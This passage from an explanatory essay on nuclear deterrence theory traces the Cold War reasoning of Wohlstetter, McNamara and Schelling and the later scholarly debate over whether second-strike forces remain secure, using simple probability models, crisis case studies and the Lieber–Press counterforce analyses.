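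RAND's analysts tried to assume less Soviet strength than American intelligence did, but they still overestimated it. One of their hypothetical attacks for 1961 used 250 intercontinental missiles. That September, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for them. American bombers were easy targets, but the Soviet Union had very few of the missiles that RAND expected it to aim at them.

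### Six hurdles

Wohlstetter (1958) took the argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which attacked the widespread belief that two states with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other, like Oppenheimer's two scorpions in a bottle. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if Russia had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, an attack would still appeal only to an insane adventurer. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Russia could fire a thousand missiles at each bomber. Even if the bombers stood far apart in extremely strong shelters, he put each one's chance of surviving at about one in a million. With that many missiles, each needs only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying its target to produce those odds.

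Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory weapon must clear and found that every system then in service or planned would have trouble with at least one.

| Hurdle | Weapons that struggled with it |
|---|---|
| Operate safely and affordably for years of peace | Bombers kept constantly in the air, which were expensive and prone to accidents |
| Survive the enemy's attack | Bombers waiting on runways, especially against missiles fired from the sea |
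| Receive a decision to retaliate | Polaris submarines, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy communication centres |
| Reach enemy territory | Medium-range bombers, which needed tankers or bases near the Soviet Union |
| Get past air and missile defences | Minuteman and Polaris missiles, which were too small to carry many decoys |
| Destroy the target despite shelters and evacuation | Minuteman and Polaris again, because they had small warheads and poor accuracy |

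A weapon must clear every hurdle to be useful for retaliation, so the chances of clearing each one multiply. With a hypothetical 80% chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, weapons would destroy their targets only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Clearing one hurdle can also make another harder to clear. A missile small enough to hide has less room for decoys, and a submarine deep in the ocean is harder to reach by radio.

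Shelters could make the last hurdle much higher. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000. If the inhabitants had strong blast shelters, the attacker would need about 60 weapons to do the same damage, and shelters deep in rock might raise the number above a thousand. Neither superpower ever built such shelters for most of its people.

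Wohlstetter also doubted that the United States could save its bombers by spreading them over more bases. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a single Soviet missile costing perhaps 16 million dollars could destroy it. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the cost-exchange ratio at about ten to one in the attacker's favour. He recommended a mixture of protective measures and thought it a mistake simply to match Soviet weapons in number or quality. Not all his admirers accepted this. In 1959 an American air force magazine reprinted the essay (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*) and agreed in an editorial that only surviving weapons count, but concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming".

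### McNamara's criteria

Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, needed a limit on what the armed forces could ask for. His adviser William Kaufmann recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* that air force leaders wanted more missiles and bombers, and that McNamara kept asking him where the limit was. Damage limitation could not provide one, because every new Soviet missile was another target. Planners could set a limit by targeting cities, which do not move, so in the absence of defences it is easy to work out how many weapons a given level of damage requires (Leitenberg 2026). During 1963 McNamara turned abruptly from a strategy of avoiding cities to one of threatening them, according to the chapter *Assured Destruction* in Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels's history of nuclear strategy.

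McNamara (1967), in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, defined assured destruction as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor at any time during a nuclear exchange, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. Planners had to assume the worst plausible attack. The enemy also had to believe that the capability was real and that the United States would use it.

McNamara changed his measure of unacceptable damage several times. An early version, quoted by Payne (2023) in *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting*, was the destruction of 30 per cent of the Soviet population, half of Soviet industry and 150 cities. In 1964 McNamara spoke of 25 per cent of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. The best-known version was 20 to 25 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry. In a passage quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, his aides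 Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith described this level as McNamara's judgement, which two presidents accepted and Congress did not dispute.

His analysts had found sharply diminishing returns from adding warheads, which helps explain where he set the limit. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on Enthoven and Smith's book, 100 one-megaton warheads that reached their targets would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry. The second hundred would therefore kill about 15 million more people, less than half as many as the first, because the first hundred would already have hit the largest cities, and further warheads would add even less.

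These figures did not show that Soviet leaders would find the loss of 20 per cent of their people unbearable but accept the loss of 10 per cent. Wohlstetter had noted that the Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. The criteria were more useful for saying no to the generals. Curtis LeMay, who had long commanded the nuclear bombers, thought McNamara was giving up the ability to win a nuclear war, according to a passage by McGeorge Bundy reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011).

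By 1967 the United States had far more weapons than the criteria required. McNamara told his audience that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons and that 400 of them, once delivered, would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The alert forces could lose four-fifths of their weapons and still do that much damage. His figure for industry was a loose minimum, since his own analysts expected 100 weapons to destroy more than half. The criteria described how many weapons to buy rather than where to aim them, and American war plans still included many Soviet bases and missile sites as targets.

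Designing for survival changed how officials compared weapons. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson for the 1968 budget gave the ten-year cost of each thousand pounds of missile payload (the warheads and whatever else a missile carries).

| Missile | Cost in the inventory | Cost if it survives a light attack | Cost if it survives a heavy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II, in silos | $4.5 million | $6.9 million | $62.0 million |
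| Polaris A-3, on submarines | $14.2 million | $31.8 million | $31.8 million |

A Minuteman missile costs a third as much as a Polaris to build, but twice as much per missile that survives a heavy attack. The last two columns count only missiles that are on alert and work. The cost of Polaris does not rise between those columns because McNamara's staff assumed that a Soviet attack would not sink submarines at sea.

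### How the destruction became mutual

McNamara's standard described what the United States could do to an attacker. Meanwhile, a declassified presidential memorandum held by the National Security Archive reported that the Soviet Union was placing new missiles in dispersed, hardened silos, which would give it a secure second-strike force. McNamara estimated for Johnson that even if the United States struck first in 1971, the Soviet reply would kill 28 per cent of Americans, a larger share than he considered sufficient to deter Moscow.

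Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, named this condition by putting "mutual" in front of McNamara's "assured destruction" so that the initials spelled MAD. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates this to 1969, while other accounts say 1962. Brennan favoured missile defences and meant the acronym as a criticism of the idea that a government should want to keep both populations exposed. Supporters of the idea adopted his name anyway, and it has caused confusion ever since because people use "MAD" both for the condition and for a policy of maintaining it. The condition can exist even when a government dislikes it and plans counterforce attacks to escape it.

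### When a first strike pays

A little more algebra shows how fear can undo the deterrent effect of uncertain retaliation. Consider a government that could try a disarming strike or leave the peace alone. Give peace a value of 0. Let G be the gain if the strike succeeds, D the loss if retaliation comes, and r the probability that it comes. The expected value of striking is

(1 − r)G − rD

and this is greater than 0 only when

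r < G/(G + D).

With invented values of 5 for G and 100 for D, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. This is close to the one in twenty that follows from Brodie's reasoning, because the calculation differs only in assuming that the attacker gains nothing if it suffers retaliation.

Now let the government also believe that there is a probability q that the other side will strike first, at the same cost D. Waiting no longer has a value of 0. It has an expected value of −qD, so striking pays when

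r < (G + qD)/(G + D).

If q is 0.2, the threshold rises to 25/105, or about 24 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of retaliation would therefore deter a calm government but not a frightened one, even though the weapons and the possible gain are the same. Wohlstetter called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks", and he thought Soviet leaders might strike if they faced disaster in a smaller war or expected an American attack.

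The economist Thomas Schelling, who had worked at RAND, analysed how such fear can grow in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), calling it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he expects the other to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to. The formula gives the same result. If G is 0, meaning that neither state has anything to gain from a war, a government still does better to strike when r is smaller than q, meaning that it thinks an enemy strike more likely than enemy retaliation.

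Suppose two states each have only a 20 per cent chance of retaliating after being struck, with G and D as before. Either would do better to strike once it put the chance of an enemy attack above 16 per cent. A false alarm raises one government's estimate from 5 to 12 per cent, and it moves its bombers to other airfields. Its rival notices, cannot tell whether the move is a precaution or preparation for an attack, and puts its own forces on alert. That alert raises the first government's estimate above 16 per cent. If each state instead had a 90 per cent chance of retaliating, its estimate would have to reach almost 90 per cent before striking became the better choice. Secure forces preserve crisis stability because a government can become much more afraid of an attack and still do better by waiting.

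RAND had argued in 1956 that if the United States kept a large but unprotected bomber force, the Soviet Union could win only by striking first and would have every reason to try. Wohlstetter compared two unprotected forces to gunfighters in a Western, where the one who waits is likely to die. He particularly worried about the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was preparing to place in Europe. They could strike Soviet forces by surprise but would probably not survive a Soviet attack, so they might provoke a war they could do little to deter. McNamara's memorandum likewise listed fear of an American first strike among the reasons the Soviet Union might start a nuclear war.

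The algebra above assumes that retaliation does as much damage as a first strike. In practice, a state that has lost most of its weapons will probably do less. Suppose an enemy first strike would cause a loss of 100 but its retaliation only 60. With q still at 0.2, the threshold becomes 25/65, or about 38 per cent. Damage limitation can thus make a crisis more dangerous even if neither side expects to disarm the other completely.

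Schelling (1960) also complained that analysts had left the subject of accidental war to novelists. Wohlstetter had acknowledged that the alerts and dispersal he favoured would increase the risk of accidents. Wohlstetter praised the "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers took off on a warning but turned back unless they received an order to continue, so they would come home after a false alarm even if the radios failed. Because a ballistic missile cannot turn back, he expected leaders to take longer to decide whether to fire one and to be less likely to do so.

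### Counting the survivors

Planners need some way to estimate r, and for missiles in silos they begin with accuracy. The chance that a warhead destroys its target is

1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / aiming error)²).

The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. The aiming error is the radius of a circle around the aim point inside which half the warheads land. If the two are equal, half the warheads land close enough and the formula gives 50 per cent. The ratio is squared because warheads scatter in two dimensions, landing long or short as well as left or right. The formula roughly matches an estimate in RAND's 1956 report, which gave a one-megaton warhead a lethal radius of a little over four nautical miles against parked bombers. With an aiming error of five nautical miles, RAND expected each missile that arrived to have about a 40 per cent chance of damaging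 the aircraft.

The next table uses invented values. An attacker aims at 400 silos with warheads that have a lethal radius of 250 metres, and every missile works.

| Aiming error | Warheads per silo | Chance that a silo survives | Silos left of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1 | 34% | about 135 |
| 200 m | 2 | 11% | about 46 |
| 200 m | 4 | 1.3% | about 5 |
| 100 m | 1 | 1.3% | about 5 |

Halving the error does as much as using four times as many warheads. It also does as much as making each warhead eight times as powerful, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. According to Time's *The Atomic Arsenal*, the Pentagon in McNamara's day assumed that a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy was worth a doubling of yield, which is almost exactly what the cube-root law gives (1.25³ = 1.95). Missiles have become much more accurate since then.

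If 15 per cent of the attacker's missiles fail, one warhead per silo with an error of 100 metres leaves about 65 silos instead of 5. A second warhead on each silo, from a different missile, would reduce the number to about 10. These figures still overstate how well the attack would work, because they assume that each warhead misses independently of the others. A mistake in the guidance system could make hundreds of warheads miss in the same direction, and nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. Five or ten surviving warheads would fall far short of McNamara's criteria, but they could still destroy the centres of several large cities.

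Submarines are different because the attacker must find each one before aiming at it. Suppose a state has ten at sea and an enemy has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives. With a threshold of 5 per cent, this fleet would deter a calm government even though the enemy could expect to sink nine or ten of the boats, provided that any survivor could receive its orders.

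To bring the chance that any submarine survives below 5 per cent, the hunters would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of destroying each one. A government that already feared an attack, and so would accept up to a 24 per cent chance of a survivor, would need only about 97 per cent. Both figures assume that each submarine's chance of survival is independent of the others'. A breakthrough that exposed all the submarines at once would make the chance of a survivor much smaller than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests.

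### Why retaliate once deterrence has failed?

Retaliation also depends on whether someone will order it. If a Soviet first strike had destroyed American cities, destroying Soviet cities would not bring back the dead. If it had hit only silos and bases, retaliating against Soviet cities would invite the destruction of the American cities that remained. In either case, an American president would have little to gain by carrying out the threat, and an attacker who foresees this may not believe the threat. McNamara insisted that the American will to retaliate was unwavering, but an enemy cannot observe a president's will as it can observe a missile silo.

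Promises to protect allies are even harder to believe. Wohlstetter observed in 1958 that Europeans had begun to doubt whether the United States would use its bombers to answer an attack on them alone. The president would have to use nuclear weapons while American cities were untouched, knowing that the Soviet Union could retaliate. The problem is milder when the United States itself is attacked, because the enemy would already have killed many Americans and the survivors would be unlikely to be calm.

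For that reason many strategists think an attacker could never safely rely on the victim's restraint. If the victim's weapons have a 90 per cent chance of surviving and arriving, and w is the chance that somebody orders their use, then r is 0.9 × w. With the threshold at 5 per cent, the attacker would be deterred unless w was below about 5 per cent. It would have to be about 95 per cent sure that whoever was left in charge of the victim's weapons would do nothing after the worst attack in history. This seems to me the best of the replies, though it weakens in a crisis, when a government with a threshold of 24 per cent could strike even if w was as high as 26 per cent.

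A state can also commit itself in advance, so that retaliation does not require a new decision. Brodie's 1946 plan would have done this by giving a separate force a commander authorised to act once bombs had fallen. British prime ministers write sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which would have let a few officers in a bunker order a launch if they lost contact with the leadership and sensors detected nuclear explosions. Such commitments deter only if the enemy knows of them. They also leave less chance to correct a mistake, and the officers meant to carry them out may still refuse.

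Schelling's own reply was that a threat can deter even if nobody would carry it out on purpose. A government can start something it does not fully control, such as a mobilisation or a fight around a besieged city, and leave the enemy to worry about where it will lead. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose a rival hopes to gain 5 by seizing a disputed city, and each side would lose 100 in a general war. A threat to start that war deliberately over the city is hard to believe. But if defending the city creates a 6 per cent risk of general war, the rival faces an expected loss of 6 for a gain of 5 and should hold back. The defender runs the same risk, so it must value the city at more than 6, which is far easier to believe than a willingness to lose 100. The weakness is that the risk has to be real, so if governments keep making such threats, one may eventually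 lead to the war both sides wanted to avoid.

Some American officials concluded that the threat was too crude. President Richard Nixon had ethical and practical doubts about MAD, and in 1974 his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, disclosed a major change in nuclear doctrine, as Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported. Schlesinger wanted smaller strikes against military targets, which a president might actually order. Payne goes further and considers deterrence by deliberately targeting civilians a dangerous relic of the Cold War. A threat of limited strikes is easier to believe. But weapons accurate enough to hit a few silos in retaliation could, in larger numbers, hit most of them in a first strike, and Soviet planners had to consider that possibility.

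## The dispute over whether the revolution ever happened

The superpowers bought more accurate missiles even after each could absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, which should have made such missiles a waste of money. They also kept competing for allies and bases in places like Angola, as if a loss there could endanger them at home. Some scholars think nuclear weapons did transform international politics and that governments were slow to understand it. Others think governments understood their position well, because a state can lose its secure second-strike capability.

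### Jervis, Waltz and the puzzle of the arms race

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued most fully for the first view in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). In earlier wars, a state had to beat the enemy's army before it could inflict its worst damage on the enemy's people, so a strong army also protected its own population. When both sides have nuclear weapons, their armies can no longer provide that protection. The winning side can suffer as much as the losing side, and extra warheads bring little advantage, as Brodie had argued in 1946.

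Jervis predicted from this that the superpowers would not fight each other and that crises between them would be rare. States would usually find it easy to defend what they already had. The outcome of a dispute would depend on which side cared more about it, and little on which side had more weapons.

Kenneth Waltz, whose theory of international politics holds that states compete because no higher authority protects them, thought nuclear weapons made that competition much safer. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) traces this argument through his writings. Governments had often gone to war because they misjudged who would win, but in a nuclear world, Waltz wrote in 1990, leaders need only make "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". He had concluded in 1988 that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". He believed a small arsenal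 was enough to deter an attack, so he came to the unpopular view that the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make the world more peaceful.

Neither man's theory predicts an arms race, so supporters of either have to blame the race on something else, usually misguided leaders or domestic politics. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, an exchange of letters by Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007), Tom Sauer gave an example. Les Aspin, President Bill Clinton's first defence secretary, wanted drastic cuts to the American arsenal after the Cold War, but mid-level Pentagon officials never gave him proposals for them. They also resisted his assistant Ashton Carter when he tried to push the plan through. The yearly budget of the nuclear weapons laboratories rose from $4 billion to $6.4 billion in the second half of the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

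### Can a state lose its second strike?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, think the puzzle disappears if we drop Jervis and Waltz's assumption that an arsenal that can survive an attack today will still be able to survive one in the future. They reject this assumption in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), which builds on their 2017 article *The New Era of Counterforce*. In that article, they argue that nuclear deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent.

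If they are right, the old reasons for rivalry still apply. A state whose forces might become vulnerable has to race to keep up with its rival's technology. It has to worry about the rival's economic growth, which pays for sensors and missiles. It values allies that can contribute money or useful territory, and it has some reason to seek a disarming capability of its own. A government that behaved this way during the Cold War would therefore have been acting sensibly, even in years when its forces were safe.

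Brendan Green reached a similar conclusion from archival research in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). He studied American policy in the 1970s, usually remembered as the decade when the United States accepted mutual vulnerability and signed treaties to confirm it. Green found officials who thought they could still shift the nuclear balance. They used arms control partly to steer the competition away from numbers of weapons, which the Soviet Union could match, and towards accuracy and electronics, where the United States led.

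This evidence shows what officials believed. Jervis never denied that they believed it, but he thought they were wrong. Which view is right depends on whether second-strike forces were as safe as he supposed.

### Submarines that the Americans could follow

Ballistic-missile submarines are the hardest case for the critics, since almost everyone regarded them as safe. From the 1950s the US Navy laid networks of microphones on the seabed, cabled to computers on shore that picked out the faint noise of submarines from the sound of the ocean. Aircraft and attack submarines then searched the area. In the late 1960s and 1970s the navy added attack submarines with large bow sonars, long towed arrays of microphones, and better onboard computers.

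Lieber and Press (2017) report that in some periods American submarines trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, from port to sea and back. A former commander of the Pacific Fleet recalled that in the mid-1980s his staff could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and "know exactly where they were". The Soviet Union discovered the problem in the late 1960s and needed more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. It eventually withdrew its submarines to protected waters near its coast.

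In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Green argued that American intelligence had also made real progress against Soviet land-based mobile missiles, and that scholars had badly underrated how much it could learn about such weapons. The best-known test from those years, the 1991 Gulf War, suggests the opposite. The American-led coalition controlled the air over Iraq but still had enormous difficulty finding Iraqi mobile missiles, as Lieber and Press themselves acknowledge in their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*.

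The submarine record shows that submarines at sea are not inherently safe. It also shows that a fleet that relies on hiding can go from safe to exposed almost at once without its owner knowing. A silo, by contrast, becomes vulnerable gradually as missiles improve, and its owner can watch this happen.

The record does not show that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union. Following a submarine is easier than sinking all of the submarines within the same few minutes, and the Soviet Union also had well over a thousand missiles in silos. Lieber and Press themselves wrote in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006) that neither side came close to a first-strike capability in the later Cold War. Although the Soviet navy was in serious trouble for years, Soviet retaliation stayed secure because it did not depend on the navy alone.

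### The sums on accuracy

The 2017 article contains the best-known calculations on the critics' side. Lieber and Press used the standard formula for silos to calculate the chance that a single American warhead would destroy a missile silo able to withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. For a land-based missile, the chance rose from 54 per cent in 1985 to 74 per cent in 2017. For a submarine missile with the larger of its two warheads, it rose from 9 to 80 per cent, which meant that American submarines, once useful mainly against cities, had become able to attack silos.

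Breakdowns account for most of the remaining 20 per cent, since missiles that work now almost always land close enough. The Belfer Center summary gives 90 per cent for the submarine warhead, probably because it assumes fewer breakdowns.

An attacker can make up for failures by sending more than one warhead to each silo. Planners long thought this would not work well because of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys the next. Warheads must arrive at least three to five seconds apart to avoid each other's blast and radiation. But an explosion near the ground raises a cloud of dust and debris within six to eight seconds, which can destroy anything flying through it at high speed and takes about 20 minutes to settle. So only two warheads could reach a silo before the cloud formed, and if the first missed, its dust protected the silo from a third. A missile that breaks down in flight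 raises no dust, so only misses cause this problem, and Lieber and Press argue that it became rare as misses did.

They then worked out how many targets would survive an attack on 100 shelters for mobile missiles or 200 silos.

| Attacking weapon | Warheads per target | Shelters left of 100 | Silos left of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III as it was in 1985 | 2 | 8 | 42 |
| Trident II with large warhead, replacing missiles that fail at launch | 2 | 0 | 0 |
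| Trident II with large warhead, no replacement | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trident II with small warhead and improved fuse | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If two warheads each have a 54 per cent chance of destroying a silo, 21 per cent of the silos would survive (0.46²), or 42 out of 200. At 80 per cent, 8 would survive, and at 90 per cent, only 2. The improved fuse in the last row measures whether the warhead will fall short or overshoot and adjusts the height of the explosion to compensate. The physicist Theodore Postol had analysed it, and Lieber and Press concluded that it roughly tripled the number of American submarine warheads that could threaten silos.

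Lieber and Press say that these results come from a model, and that real results would depend on the quality of intelligence and on whether the victim launched on warning. In his 2026 study of American counterforce, Leitenberg lists fratricide as one of several constraints on such attacks, along with unreliable missiles, bias in their aim and launch on warning. Better accuracy doesn't help against launch on warning, because the victim's missiles would have left their silos before the attacking warheads arrived.

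Accuracy also affects how many people a counterforce strike would kill. To crush a silo with a large warhead, the attacker must explode it so close to the ground that it spreads fallout. A small warhead can explode high enough to avoid this and still crush the silo, if it lands very close to it. Against a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, the largest bomb that can do this without much fallout has a yield of 0.35 kilotons, about a fortieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. It must typically land within 10 to 15 metres of the silo.

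Lieber and Press used a US Defense Department program to compare two nuclear attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. Ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level would kill millions of people across the peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploding in the air would destroy the same sites, with at least 95 per cent confidence for each, and would kill about as many people as a conventional operation if the sites were outside cities. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows where the real sites are, so Lieber and Press placed the five targets around the country's edges. The comparison is more trustworthy than the death toll of either attack. The difference in deaths matters because a leader who expects to kill millions has a reason to hold back besides fear of retaliation, and the low-yield option weakens that reason.

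### Watching North Korea's roads

The 2017 article again used North Korea as its example for mobile launchers, and measured how much of the road network American sensors could cover. A radar satellite can detect moving vehicles in a strip about 150 kilometres wide, at night and through cloud. Each satellite has a useful view of the country about two and a half times a day, though mountains hide about a tenth of the roads. If the United States and its allies pooled their satellites, as little as 24 minutes might pass between views.

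Drones could fill some of the gaps. Four large drones flying 80 kilometres outside the border could watch 54 per cent of the roads continuously. Four stealthy drones inside the country, each with five minutes to reach a suspicious vehicle, could inspect targets on 84 per cent of the roads. Together, the two groups could cover 97 per cent.

That last figure, 97 per cent, is the share of roads that a camera or radar could see, not the share of launchers that an attacker could destroy. An attacker would still have to tell a launcher from a lorry, keep the drones alive and hit the vehicle before it reached a tunnel. North Korea's launchers are also easier to hunt than China's or Russia's. China covers about 80 times the area and Russia about 140 times, and both have air defences and anti-satellite weapons that North Korea lacks.

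Lieber and Press expect countries hunting for nuclear forces to do well even after their targets respond, because the hunters are usually richer and because many countermeasures create a new weakness. A launcher that stops using its radio, for example, is harder to find but also harder to send orders to. Critics doubt that this advantage extends to the best-protected forces. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019) object that Lieber and Press's article gave no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines were in danger. Lieber and Press concede in the article that finding modern, well-run submarines in a large ocean is still a substantial challenge, and that countries with considerable resources can keep their forces survivable.

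### Does having more warheads help?

Jervis's prediction that superiority would be useless can be tested separately by looking at who wins disputes. Two statistical studies in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig examined the 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which nuclear states faced each other. He divided them into pairs of opponents and counted each member of a pair separately, which gave 52 observations. The state with more warheads achieved its basic aims in 14 of 26 cases (54 per cent), compared with 4 of 26 (15 per cent) for the state with fewer.

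His explanation starts from Schelling's idea that a crisis is a contest in running risks. Suppose a dispute is worth 5 to each side, and in a nuclear war the weaker side would lose 100 but the stronger side only 50, because it could destroy some enemy weapons before they were used. The weaker side should give way once the risk of war passes 5 per cent, while the stronger can hold out until 10 per cent. Jervis would answer that no leader thinks this way about losses that large. If the smaller loss would already end the country as a functioning society, being able to inflict a larger one would not make its leaders more willing to risk war.

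Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, drew on 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to give something up. States with nuclear weapons were no more successful than states without them. They think a nuclear threat over a limited prize is hard to believe because using the bomb would bring international outrage and perhaps ruin the territory in dispute.

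The two studies differ mainly because they measure different things. Kroenig compared nuclear states with each other and counted successful defence as well as successful demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands, and many of their targets had no nuclear weapons. It is quite possible that the bomb is a poor tool for taking things but that a larger arsenal gives some advantage to a state standing firm.

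Both also rest on thin evidence. Kroenig's gap amounts to ten outcomes, and some of his 26 pairs come from the same crisis, so they are not independent tests. The United States had nuclear superiority in many of them and was usually stronger in other ways too. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but it also controlled the sea around Cuba, and President John Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. We cannot tell from a count of wins and losses which of these factors decided the outcome.

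Jeffrey Lantis pointed to cases where overwhelming superiority achieved little (Lantis and colleagues). In 2003 Saddam Hussein, who had no nuclear weapons, remained confident until late in the crisis that the United States would not dare to attack him. North Korea and Iran continued their nuclear programmes despite American threats. These cases support Sechser and Fuhrmann more than they refute Kroenig, whose claim concerns crises between nuclear-armed states.

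### Wars between nuclear states

Waltz's claim about war is easier to check, because nuclear states have fought each other on three occasions serious enough to test it.

On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a small island in the river Ussuri that both countries claimed, and killed about 30 men. A larger battle with tanks and artillery followed two weeks later. That summer Soviet officials signalled that they were considering an attack on China's nuclear installations, and one asked an American diplomat how the United States would react. By October the Chinese leadership had left Beijing for fear of a surprise attack, and the two governments had resumed negotiations.

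When China attacked Soviet troops in 1969, it had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had no missile that could reach Moscow, so mutually assured destruction did not exist between the two countries. The case is still a problem for the simpler forms of the theory of the nuclear revolution, because a weak nuclear state attacked a far stronger one, which at least discussed a disarming strike.

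In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them out after about two months of fighting. The two armies' official figures add up to nearly 1,000 dead, and some estimates are much higher. Political scientists commonly define a war as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and the standard list of wars includes Kargil. But India ordered its aircraft not to cross the line, even though attacking Pakistani supply routes beyond it would have made the fighting easier.

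India was less cautious in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets across Pakistan, and within four days it was hitting air and missile bases with suspected nuclear roles. Pakistan answered with missiles, drones and aircraft. On 10 May, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but its defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire that day, having acknowledged dozens of deaths in total.

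Strategists explain such fighting by the stability-instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder described in 1965. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can fight a smaller war with less fear that it will escalate, so stability at the nuclear level makes lower levels of conflict less stable. Jervis accepted this point, though it is hard to reconcile with his prediction that crises would be rare.

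The paradox fits Kargil only in part. Pakistan's conventional forces are weaker than India's, so if the two sides' nuclear weapons cancelled out, Pakistan should have been afraid to attack. S. Paul Kapur, a specialist on South Asia, argued in 2005 that Pakistan instead relied on the danger of escalation, and could attack because India feared that a full conventional reply might end in nuclear use. Lieber and Press (2016) note in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that Pakistan openly plans to use nuclear weapons against an overwhelming Indian invasion, much as NATO planned to use them against a Soviet one. On this reading, the danger of escalation both protects the weaker side and tempts it to attack.

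India seems to have become less deterred by the danger of nuclear escalation. It stayed on its own side of the Line of Control in 1999, bombed a single site inside Pakistan in 2019 and attacked bases across the country in 2025. The trend may not continue, but it is not what one would expect if nuclear weapons made their owners more restrained over time.

Statistics add little to this dispute because very few pairs of nuclear states have serious quarrels, and no method can extract a firm rate of war from so few. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Earlier work had implied that they were 2.7 million times less likely, but a number that large usually means that the group contained almost no wars.

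Nuclear states do fight each other, so Waltz's claim that the probability of major war between them "approaches zero" holds only if we define "major war" narrowly. Neither side in any of the three conflicts tried to conquer the other country or destroy its nuclear force, and each time the government with the stronger army held back much of its strength.

### The claim of American primacy

*The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* and its academic companion, *The End of MAD?* (both Lieber and Press, 2006), tested both theories in public by claiming that the United States would soon be able to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. Lieber and Press called this ability nuclear primacy.

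Russia's forces had decayed badly since the Soviet collapse. Its missile submarines had made about 60 patrols in 1990 and were now making about two a year, so on most days all nine were in port. Its mobile missiles rarely left their garrisons, and its radar coverage had a gap facing the Pacific. Lieber and Press ran a computer model of a surprise American attack and found a good chance that it would destroy every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held even if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than Lieber and Press had assumed, if only 70 per cent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder.

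China looked weaker still. Its 18 intercontinental missiles were in fixed positions, with their warheads in storage and their fuel tanks empty, and fuelling them took about two hours. Lieber and Press expected the United States to keep a first-strike capability against China for a decade or more.

Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, disputed Lieber and Press's facts. Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, replied that Russia's newest missile, which they said was held back by failed tests, had failed once in 15 flights, and that old missiles still worked when Russia tested them. He also argued that Russia would detect at least part of an attack, because American missiles fired from the Pacific could not reach all the necessary targets and Russian radars would detect those fired from elsewhere. Lieber and Press had suggested that Russia might fall to 150 land-based missiles, but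 Podvig expected about half of those to be on mobile launchers. Little was known about how often the launchers patrolled, but he thought it a stretch to assume they never did. If one in ten of 75 launchers were out in the forest on a given day, seven missiles would survive.

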